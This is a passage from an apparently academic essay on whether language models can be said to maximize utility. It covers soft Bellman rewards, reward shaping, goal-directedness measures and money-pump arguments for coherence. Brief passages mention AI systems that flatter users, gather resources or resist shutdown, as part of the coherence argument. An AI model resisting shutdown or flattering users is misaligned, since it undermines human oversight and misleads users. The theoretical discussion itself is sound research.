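| 20% | −1.332 | 0.500 | −0.832 | 0 |

Always answering "A" would earn the first model more reward but no bonus, and an even split would earn it a larger bonus but too little reward. Only its actual 80–20 split reaches zero, the highest possible total. The second model's 20–80 split likewise maximizes the total under its own function. A model that chose by coin toss would do the same under a function that gives −0.693 to both letters.

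### The same policy with different rewards

The reward β log π(a|s) is only one of infinitely many that fit. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to every text, with zero for finished texts. Researchers call it a potential. Replace the reward with

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − Φ(s′).

Over a whole reply, the potential of each intermediate text is subtracted once and added once, so only the potential of the prompt remains, and every possible reply to that prompt gains the same amount. In the soft Bellman equations, Q(s,a) and V(s) both rise by Φ(s), so their difference and the optimal policy stay the same. This change to the reward is called potential-based reward shaping.

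Shaping can make a reward function look very different. Suppose the first model almost always ends its reply straight after the letter, and we give the text ending in "A" a potential of 10 and all other texts a potential of zero. The reward for "A" falls from −0.223 to −10.223, while the reward for "B" stays at −1.609. The token after "A" now earns an extra 10, so the optimal policy still picks "A" 80% of the time, but someone who looked only at the rewards for "A" and "B" would think the model had a strong aversion to the malaria charity.

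The two reward functions also differ in how far ahead a maximizer must look. Under the original one, every text has a value of zero, so a maximizer never needs to look beyond the next token. Under the altered one, it accepts a loss of about 10 to gain 10 one token later. The same policy is therefore consistent with either a short-sighted or a far-sighted maximizer. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a short-sighted one.

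If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a reward function contains 100,000 numbers for each unfinished text. The policy provides only 99,999 independent probabilities for that text, because they must sum to one. This leaves one free number per text, its potential. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed environment and a fixed weight on entropy, the rewards that produce a given policy differ only in these potentials. The weight on entropy, β, is a further choice, since doubling both β and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged. Observing an agent with the same rewards in a sufficiently different environment can remove much of the ambiguity, but a language model's environment always follows the same rule, which adds the chosen token to the text.

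### Reading the logits as values

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, conclude from the same equations that a language model is always an optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Write l(s,a) for the logit of token a and let β be the temperature. The softmax formula is then the third soft Bellman equation with Q equal to l, and rearranging the first equation gives the reward:

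r(s,a) = l(s,a) − V(s′).

This is the earlier reward β log π(a|s) with V as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues prove that when a model builds a text token by token, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, because the model can never return to an earlier text. They add that the reward may not be smooth or well-behaved.

*LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the logits pick out a unique reward. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If we add 7 to every next-token logit after "A", no probability changes, while the reward for "A" falls by 7. The reward is unique only because the paper treats the logits as values, so two models with identical behaviour could receive different rewards.

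*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward as "found inside" large language models. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof behind this claim assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. If the writers had all skillfully pursued one goal, a reward recovered from the model might reveal that goal. But a model's logits are an optimal soft Q-function for some reward even if the model was trained on spam and bad advice.

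The equations can also produce a utility for a whole reply, because the token rewards β log π(a|s) add up to β times the logarithm of the reply's probability. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* establishes a one-to-one correspondence between models that generate text token by token and models that score whole texts, and shows that this correspondence is a special case of the soft Bellman equation. The summed reward is an odd measure of what a model values, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and so an extra token can never raise the total. Without the entropy bonus, a maximizer would favour short replies simply because they are short.

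### Rewards relative to a reference policy

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning often penalize it for moving too far from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually an earlier version of the model. The reward that makes the final policy π optimal is then

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) − β log π_ref(a|s).

The penalty adds β log π_ref(a|s) to the right-hand side of the first soft Bellman equation. This cancels the second term of the reward, so Q(s,a) is again β log π(a|s) and the rest of the derivation is the same. A token now has a positive reward if the final model gives it a higher probability than the reference does.

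The choice of reference can reverse the apparent preference. Our first model still answers "A" 80% of the time. If the reference gives "A" a probability of 50%, the reward is 0.470 for "A" and −0.916 for "B". If that probability is 90%, the rewards are −0.118 and 0.693, so the model now seems to favour the opera house.

Comparing a model with a well-chosen reference can still be informative. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The rewards, calculated relative to the model before this training, identified the incorrect words. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, compared a fine-tuned model with a version saved halfway through its fine-tuning. In an arithmetic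 answer that multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, the mistaken digit received a low reward. Further training on rewards of this type improved all four models they tested.

The useful information in both findings came from what training had changed. We could not have predicted either one from the theorem alone, because the formula would also have produced a reward for the policy of a model trained to prefer incorrect salaries.

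### Utilities for a single choice

If a model chooses only one token, we can get utilities without rewards or future values. Buchanan and Foster's equivalence between softmax and the random utility model takes the utility of token i to be

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ,

where uᵢ is its logit, τ is the temperature and each εᵢ is an independent random number from the standard Gumbel distribution. Picking the token with the highest total gives exactly the softmax probabilities.

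A comparison with waiting times shows why. Suppose buses from several companies arrive at random, at average rates of λ₁, λ₂ and so on per hour. The next bus belongs to company i with probability λᵢ/Σⱼ λⱼ, which is that company's share of the total rate. If there are two companies, and the first averages four buses an hour and the second one, the next bus comes from the first company 80% of the time.

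A Gumbel random number is minus the logarithm of a waiting time for an event with a rate of 1. Call this waiting time Eᵢ, so that εᵢ = −log Eᵢ. Dividing the total utility by τ gives

Uᵢ/τ = uᵢ/τ − log Eᵢ = −log(Eᵢ · exp(−uᵢ/τ)).

The quantity inside the last brackets is also a waiting time, for an event with a rate of exp(uᵢ/τ). Because of the minus sign, the highest utility belongs to the shortest wait. The probability that token i wins is therefore its share of the total rate:

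P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

This is the softmax formula. For the model that answers "A" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by log 4, or 1.386. The model answers "B" whenever the noise added to "B" exceeds the noise added to "A" by more than 1.386, which happens 20% of the time.

The derivation works for any logits. To use them as a measure of preference, Buchanan and Foster add assumptions that softmax does not guarantee. Each logit must equal a utility multiplied by a constant, plus a number that is the same for every token in the prompt. That number cancels when we compare two tokens in one prompt. The constant must be the same in every prompt, or a logit gap of 1.386 could correspond to different utility differences in different prompts.

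### Why these results exclude no behaviour

A model that flatters every user maximizes a reward of this kind, and so does one that insults every user. If a model misspells "malaria" in 1% of its replies, the formula assigns the misspelling exactly the reward that makes a 1% rate optimal. Every model is optimal under its own reward function, so we cannot use the function to distinguish what a model aims at from what it gets wrong. Because the theorem is compatible with anything a model might do, knowing that it applies gives us no reason to expect one reply rather than another.

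The reward also contains no information that isn't already in the policy. We compute the reward from the policy with r = β log π, and recover the policy from the reward with π = exp(r/β). To find the reward for a token in a new prompt, we must first run the model on that prompt and read off the token's probability, which is what we wanted to predict.

Suppose three prompts each offer two of the donations, and the model's preferences are circular, as in the example at the start of this section. It picks the malaria charity over the opera house, the opera house over the bank, and the bank over the malaria charity, each 80% of the time. All three results fit perfectly if each prompt has its own utilities, but not if the utilities have to stay the same across prompts.

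Suppose instead that each donation must have the same utility in all three prompts, with softmax noise at a temperature of 1. The first result then puts the malaria charity 1.386 above the opera house, and the second puts the opera house 1.386 above the bank. The malaria charity must therefore be 2.773 above the bank, so the model should choose it over the bank 94% of the time. It does so only 20% of the time, so no such utility function fits this model. Without the requirement, some utility function would fit every model.

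### What the objection defeats

Some utility function fits every possible policy, so the fact that one fits a model's behaviour can't support a conclusion that isn't true of every policy. For example, a model that always stops when its user asks maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it does so. We therefore can't conclude that a model will resist shutdown just because it maximizes a utility function and shutdown would prevent it from doing so. Nor can anyone show that a model is safe by showing that it maximizes no utility function, because every model maximizes one.

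The predictive claim is still substantive, because a simple utility function can fail to predict a model's choices in new contexts. The model with circular preferences would fail such a test for donations, and a different model might pass. Some contrived function fits any model, but a simple one that predicts a particular model well is still informative, just as a straight line through a hundred points is informative even though some complicated curve passes through any hundred points.

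The objection also does not settle the causal claim. The formula β log π(a|s) uses only the probabilities, so it assigns the same rewards to two networks with identical probabilities, even if one compares the value of the donations and the other retrieves stock phrases about charity.

The objection also doesn't rule out arguments about which systems people are likely to build or train. Shah accepts that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. Grace (2021) replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments may count against a behaviour without ruling it out.

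## What would make the attribution informative?

Attributing a utility function to a language model is informative only if the model could have behaved in ways that the function would not fit. The model with circular preferences over three donations failed such a test, but only because each donation had to keep the same utility in all three prompts. Researchers have proposed several requirements of this kind. Some limit what utility can depend on, and others require a goal to predict the behaviour better than a rival description does. Even under a strict requirement, the same behaviour can still come from different goals pursued in different ways.

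### Limiting what utility can depend on

Suppose a researcher lists 500 outcomes, such as donations to 500 charities, and gives each one a single utility that applies in every comparison. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs. A random utility model with an average utility and a noise level for each outcome has to reproduce the choice frequencies for all these pairs with only 1,000 parameters. A language model's choices could easily fail to fit the random utility model, but they would always fit if each pair could have its own utilities.

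The gain grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Suppose we record only which option the model picks more often in each pair, and ignore ties. Three outcomes allow eight patterns of choice, of which six match a ranking and two are cycles.

| Outcomes | Pairs | Share of possible patterns that match a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 500 | 124,750 | 1 in a number with more than 36,000 digits |

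A good fit to 500 outcomes is therefore not due to chance, but it may reflect a trivial preference. A model that always picked the charity with the longer name would match a ranking perfectly. To detect this, the researcher can describe each donation in several ways and require the donation's utility to stay the same. With five descriptions of each outcome, the same 1,000 parameters have to fit 25 × 124,750 = 3,118,750 pairs of descriptions, and a preference for long names would produce contradictory choices between the same outcomes.

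The researcher should decide what counts as a separate outcome before seeing the model's answers. If a model favours malaria nets in English and the opera house in Italian, the researcher could keep the utility function by treating "a donation requested in Italian" as a separate outcome. Some distinctions like this are reasonable, as with the online shop whose refunds depend on its returns policy. But each one adds parameters and removes a test that the function could have failed.

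Fit alone is still not enough. A model that tosses a coin for every answer fits perfectly, with 500 equal utilities. A useful test must also measure how much the utility function helps us predict the model's answers.

### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Daniel Dennett distinguishes between predicting a system from its physical make-up and predicting it as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this choice into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. Physics describes a falling stone better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because both descriptions are about equally simple. The agent description is simpler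 for the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a long list of apparently arbitrary weights.

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. A class that could fit any behaviour has to spread its probability over all possible behaviours, so it gains little from fitting the one that occurred.

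Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle that moved around a small grid with four coloured balloons. They compared describing the triangle as an agent, which heads for a balloon with occasional mistakes, and as a device, which chooses each move from the previous move and the cell in front. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was hundreds of millions of times more probable. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times more probable. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. For random movement, the device description had a 92% probability, although neither description predicted the movement well, so this kind of comparison can favour the better of two poor explanations.

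The verdict also depends on which agents the researcher considers. In one run the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device description did better than a description of an agent with a single fixed goal, but worse than one of an agent that sometimes changes goals. A language model that moves between personas raises the same difficulty. Allowing goals to change may be realistic, but it also makes the agent description more flexible and so harder to refute.

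We can make a similar comparison by measuring how much a utility function compresses the data. Listing the model's choice in each of the 124,750 pairs takes 124,750 bits. A ranking of the 500 outcomes takes about 3,767 bits, plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. If the ranking predicts 90% of the choices, the corrections take about 58,500 bits, and the total is about half the original. If it predicts fewer than about 60%, it saves nothing.

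The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes comparing the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the behaviour that achieves it. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. On Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

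K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D + g,

where D measures the complexity of the beliefs. A high g means that the goal is simple but that only a complex policy can achieve it so well. A contrived function that rewards a policy for following itself contains a copy of the policy. K(U) is then about as large as K(π), and g is close to zero.

The definition ignores computing time, which causes problems with very slow programs. A short program can play perfect Go by searching through every possible game, since it needs only the rules and a search procedure, so the perfect player would get a low g. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), a reader raised a general version of this objection. Kosoy agreed and called the measure a toy model, to be replaced by one that also counts computing time. Kosoy had also conjectured that a sufficiently goal-directed policy determines its utility function,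 but accepted that this was false as stated. Setting the utility to zero after an action the policy never takes can leave the same policy optimal.

### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a policy's behavior by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

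To calculate it, we first need to know how an imperfect maximizer of U would behave. MacDermott and colleagues use a family of policies π_β that give action a in situation s a probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s,a)), where Q is the value of the action under U. A high β means that the policy nearly always takes the best action, and β = 0 means that it chooses at random. If there are n actions to choose from, the score for a single decision is

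MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)],

where E is the average over the situations that arise and the actions that π takes. For a series of decisions, we add up the terms. Multiplying all the utilities by two leaves the score unchanged, because halving β cancels the effect.

In their example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal probability and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 2, because exp(log 2) = 2, exp(−log 2) = 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then

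0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistently bad results are unlikely to be an accident. They add that anyone who objects can give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance.

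The score depends heavily on which inputs the utility function can use. Suppose we give the charity prompt many times, with the malaria charity as option "A" in half the prompts and "B" in the other half. The table gives the MEG of four policies for the best-fitting utility function of each type.

| Policy | Utility depends on the donation | Utility depends on the letter | Utility depends on the whole prompt and the letter |
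|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the malaria charity 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always picks the opera house | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always answers "A" | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, every policy that always gives the same answer to the same prompt gets the maximum score, which is the triviality objection again. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a deterministic policy is always maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative, so they let utility depend only on variables other than the system's actions. Another option is to penalize complicated utility functions.

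Even with a well-chosen domain, it may be unclear which goal a system has. MacDermott and colleagues studied a policy that moved through a grid to a target region, and enlarged the region from one square to four. The policy's score for the original goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted this better. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that such scores only express how well a formal model fits a system. Researchers can still test particular hypotheses against each other, for example by replacing the cheese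 with some other food, but this conclusion counts against claiming that a high score reveals a system's one true goal.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

These measures all assume something about how a system turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour cannot supply this assumption. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer the person's reward function R. The observer also has to infer the planner p, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. The observed policy π reveals only that

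p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. Suppose a language model always picks the malaria charity over the opera house. The following explanations all fit:

- The model values the malaria charity more, and picks what it values more.
- The model values the opera house more, and picks what it values less.
- The model values neither, and picks the malaria charity out of habit.

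Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot rule out the strange explanations by preferring simpler ones. Reversing both parts of any sensible pair of a planner and a reward function, (p, R), gives (−p, −R), which produces the same behaviour because the two reversals cancel. A program needs only a few more symbols to describe the reversed pair, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes a reward function from its opposite.

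Simplicity doesn't rule out habit either. Any pair that explains a policy is also a recipe for producing it, so a short addition turns the pair into the instruction "follow this policy, whatever the reward". If p_π is the planner that always produces π, then in any reasonable programming language

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small constant. The habit explanation is therefore always close to the simplest one available. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that a realistic account of a human being is more complex than this, because it has to specify the size of every bias.

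The result matters when the planner changes. If further training made the model better at getting what it values, it would keep funding malaria nets under the first explanation in the list and switch to the opera house under the second. The result also matters to anyone who wants to give the model what it prefers. It does not affect predictions about a model that stays the same, since (p, R) and (−p, −R) imply the same choices in every situation.

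Observing more behaviour can't solve the problem, because the observer already knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the planner or the reward that we can't derive from observation. The most common one is noisy rationality, under which a chooser is more likely to take options it values more. This rules out the reversed planner. In MEG, the assumption amounts to requiring β to be positive, and random utility models build it in. Researchers can also specify particular biases in advance. For example, someone who averages a model's answers over both orders of the options assumes that a tendency to pick the first one is a flaw in the planner rather than something the model values.

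Under strong assumptions, experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, according to a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The assumptions are that the agent observes its surroundings completely, maximizes utility without error and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and that the experimenter can design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think agents built from language models are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions.

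### Does a desire require an internal state?

Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson could accept successful prediction as sufficient for having a desire if the behaviour is complex enough. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske also require suitable internal states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) applies both views to language models.

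They find strong evidence for internal representations. One of their main examples is a language model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe (a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity) identified what was on each square with an error rate of 1.7%. However, a model can represent the board in this way without having a preference for winning.

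Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence that language models have desires inconclusive. Coding agents make plans, test their work and try again when something fails, and this behavior is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. But users supply the agents' goals, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of aims. They see instability as the most serious threat to the case for desires, since a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does.

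Someone who attributes a utility function to a language model can explain in two ways why it pursues different goals in different sessions. One is that every session creates a new agent, so one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Each agent then makes few choices. If a session covers only three outcomes, 75% of the possible patterns of pairwise choices match a ranking anyway, so a match is weak evidence of a preference. The other explanation is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the different answers. This is informative if it predicts how the answers will change with what the user seems to want, but not if the researcher decides what would please the user only after reading the answer.

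Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. Recent experiments suggest that this access is not enough. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their probes could not identify a network's task from its weights. They argue that many different mechanisms can serve the same goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with internal activity. Their classifier could distinguish versions of Llama-2-7B that had learned from one token in each text from versions that had learned from every token, even on a second set of texts. But this difference in training may not correspond to a difference in goals.

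Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural and internal tests. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square in a grid made of text. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, as we would expect if the model was pursuing the goal. But when they added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A utility function that depended only on reaching the goal would not predict this.

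The researchers then used probes to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map, so the model may have been pursuing the right goal with wrong beliefs. The causal evidence was weaker. They replaced some of the internal activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else, but this changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once. Even a clearer result would have been about the model's beliefs about where things were, but a causal claim about utility needs evidence about an internal state that represents how good an outcome is.

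### Checks for an attribution

A researcher who attributes a utility function to a language model can make the claim testable in five ways:

1. State the domain. Before collecting answers, list the outcomes, say which descriptions count as the same outcome, and specify the persona and contexts that the claim covers.
2. Measure the fit. Report the number of parameters and choices, and how much better the function predicts than random guessing does.
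3. Predict choices in new contexts. Keep the fitted utilities fixed and apply them to wordings and tasks that played no part in the fitting.
4. Intervene. Swap the consequences of two options and see whether the model's choice follows the consequence or the label. For a causal claim, also change the internal state that supposedly represents the value of an outcome, and see whether the choices that depend on it change together.
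5. Compare rival explanations. Test the function against position bias, stock phrases and simple rules of thumb, and state what it assumes about the planner.

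## Must capable systems become expected-utility maximizers?

Whether a utility function predicts one model's choices is a question for experiment. The coherence argument aims at a much broader conclusion, that any sufficiently capable system will behave like an expected-utility maximizer, because a system that doesn't will make avoidable losses. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro sketched the argument in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. In outline, it runs as follows:

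1. An agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximizer will in some situations choose a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some respect that it cares about and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems won't choose dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximizers.

Advocates often add that such systems would gather resources and resist being shut down. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that concluding that a system will maximize expected utility is useful only if it helps us predict what the system will do. The conclusion doesn't do this by itself, because any behaviour fits some utility function. To make a prediction, advocates also have to say what kinds of outcome the system cares about, such as money or the number of children with malaria nets, and defend that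 assumption separately.

### Pumping money from circular preferences

The usual evidence that incoherent preferences are costly is the money pump, a series of trades that a chooser accepts one by one and that together leave it worse off. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, begins with an academic in 1955 who might get any of three contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
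|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The academic prefers the more prestigious post when the salaries differ by $500, and the better-paid post when they differ by $1,000. So the academic prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The academic starts with an offer of A. The dean asks for a $20 bribe to replace A with C, another $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. The academic pays each time and ends up with the original offer, $60 poorer.

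An academic who knew all the offers in advance could avoid this. Moving from C to B would lead to paying for A, and C is better than A with a bribe on top, so the academic would take C and stop. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help:

1. The academic can pay $20 to settle on A immediately.
2. If the academic doesn't pay, the dean offers B.
3. If the academic also refuses B, the dean offers C. Refusing C means keeping A for free.

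At the last step, the academic would take C, because they prefer C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave them with C, and they prefer B to C, so they would take B. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore leave them with B. As long as they prefer A minus $20 to B, they pay the dean, although refusing every offer would have secured A for free. If a slightly higher salary on every contract would leave the academic's preferences unchanged, a longer version of the scheme can extract more than $1,000,000.

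Whether a series of payments is a money pump depends on what counts as an outcome. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, because the traveller wanted a few days in Paris. The academic could likewise claim to value the whole sequence of contracts. Gustafsson blocks this defence by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Applying that rule requires a view about which preferences are rational, which can't be drawn from the trades alone.

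### Gaps in preferences

Few people would expect a very capable system to keep paying for what it already has. Incomplete preferences are a harder case. Suppose an agent manages a donation and has three options:

- A+: the malaria charity gets $101.
- A: the malaria charity gets $100.
- B: the opera house gets $100.

An agent prefers plan A+ to plan A but can't compare either with plan B, so no utility function represents its preferences. It starts with A+ and accepts an offer to switch to B, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. It then accepts an offer to switch from B to A. It now has A, although it could have kept A+.

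The academic's preferences required the payment to the dean, but the donation agent's preferences only permitted the two swaps, so the agent could have avoided the loss without acting against any preference.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem proves the coherence argument's key premise, that an agent must either be representable as an expected-utility maximizer or be liable to choose dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey derive a utility function from axioms, but don't show that violating those axioms leads to losses. Dutch book theorems show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that the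 agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Shah replied with a short theorem about an agent that states how much it would pay for every switch between two situations. If no cycle of switches can extract money from this agent, it can't be willing to pay for each of the switches from A to B, B to C, and C back to A. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences. Shah had already mentioned this assumption, and thought Thornley was objecting mainly to how people summarize theorems in English. They agreed that the mathematics doesn't show that an agent must have complete preferences.

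Thornley also proposed a rule that protects an agent with gaps. The agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, the donation agent would refuse A, because A is worse than A+. Keeping B is no loss by the agent's own standards, since it doesn't prefer A to B.

The rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences, provided that they are transitive and that the agent knows the coming offers and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z, which is worse than Y. The rule forbids Y, but the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so both options are worse than X. An agent that foresaw this choice would have kept X and never faced it.

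Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a formal rule for choosing among plans and proves that it prevents such losses, even when the agent is uncertain about what will happen. The proof requires only that the preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, so they don't have to be transitive. Petersen also asks whether an agent that follows the rule will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that the gaps in its preferences remain if it knows all the possible choices in advance. If options that it never considered keep appearing, some of the gaps may close in practice, but the number of options that it can't compare permanently limits how many.

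### Should past offers matter?

Gustafsson's arguments rely on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Suppose two donation agents both have B and are offered A in exchange. The first gave up A+ earlier, while the second has only ever had B. Thornley's rule forbids the first agent to swap but allows the second to. Their remaining options are identical, so separability implies that the swap is permissible for both agents or for neither.

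Gustafsson uses further assumptions to argue for completeness. One is that an agent should avoid any situation in which some permissible later choice might leave it worse off and none could leave it better off. Critics reply that the agent can enter the situation and then not make the bad choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that a great deal depends on this step, because Gustafsson later uses completeness to argue for the other axioms.

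The rules of Thornley and Petersen only choose among options that the agent's preferences leave open. This weakens a familiar objection to rules that depend on the past, which is that they make people stick to a plan when they would now prefer something else. The objection has more force against resolute choice, in which an agent carries out its original plan even against its current preferences. Separability is also a claim about rationality, so it doesn't settle what AI systems will do, which is what the coherence argument tries to predict. An AI system could follow Thornley's rule and avoid the loss whether or not philosophers approve of the rule.

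Bales suspects that the case for completeness succeeds if preferences are nothing more than dispositions to choose. An observer who watches the donation agent swap A+ for B and then refuse A can't tell that its preferences are incomplete, because an agent that ranked B first, A+ second and A last would do the same. Wentworth similarly objected to Petersen's rule on the grounds that an agent behaves as though its preferences were complete once it has settled on a plan. Petersen replied that the agent may choose differently when it faces the same options again. If it sometimes picks A+ and sometimes B when offered both, and varies in the same way between A and B, a ranking would have to place all three level. But the agent always picks A+ over A, so no ranking fits its choices. An observer needs to see repeated choices from the same options to notice this.

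### Committees that can't be exploited

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a chooser that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for a pepperoni one. No utility function over toppings fits this behaviour, but nobody can exploit it. The chooser could be a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto a change. Wentworth shows that a committee of utility maximizers with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles when there is no uncertainty. Financial markets are also very hard to exploit, but in general they have no single utility function, because what the market as a whole will hold depends on how earlier trades distributed wealth among the traders.

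Vetoes can be wasteful once chance comes in. An example from Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows how. A consumer likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer doesn't prefer gaining four apples and losing two oranges to the present situation, and doesn't prefer gaining four oranges and losing two apples either. A coin toss between these trades gives an average gain of

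(½ × 4) + (½ × −2) = 1

apple, and likewise one orange. The consumer would certainly accept one extra apple and one extra orange.

If one member of a committee wants only apples, another wants only oranges, and each can veto any trade, the committee will refuse every trade that gives up some of one fruit for more of the other. If trades in each direction are equally common, both members would do better on average by agreeing to accept them all. The committee would then accept trades that increase the total amount of fruit, as an agent with a single utility function would. Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to choose dominated strategies. Petersen disputes this.

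Lederman questions whether the consumer should want the coin toss, because the consumer will end up with one of the two trades, not the average, and prefers neither to the present situation. Under Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of choice satisfies this principle when preferences are complete, but the principle conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences have enough gaps like those in the fruit example. Without completeness, then, how a rational agent should treat risk is again an open question, and a capable system with incomplete preferences might treat risk in more than one way.

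### Is it worth becoming a maximizer?

Even complete preferences might not satisfy the other axioms. Bales notes that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however small the chance. This violates continuity. The penny may be a poor bargain when the chance is one in a billion, but it still reduces the agent's risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss.

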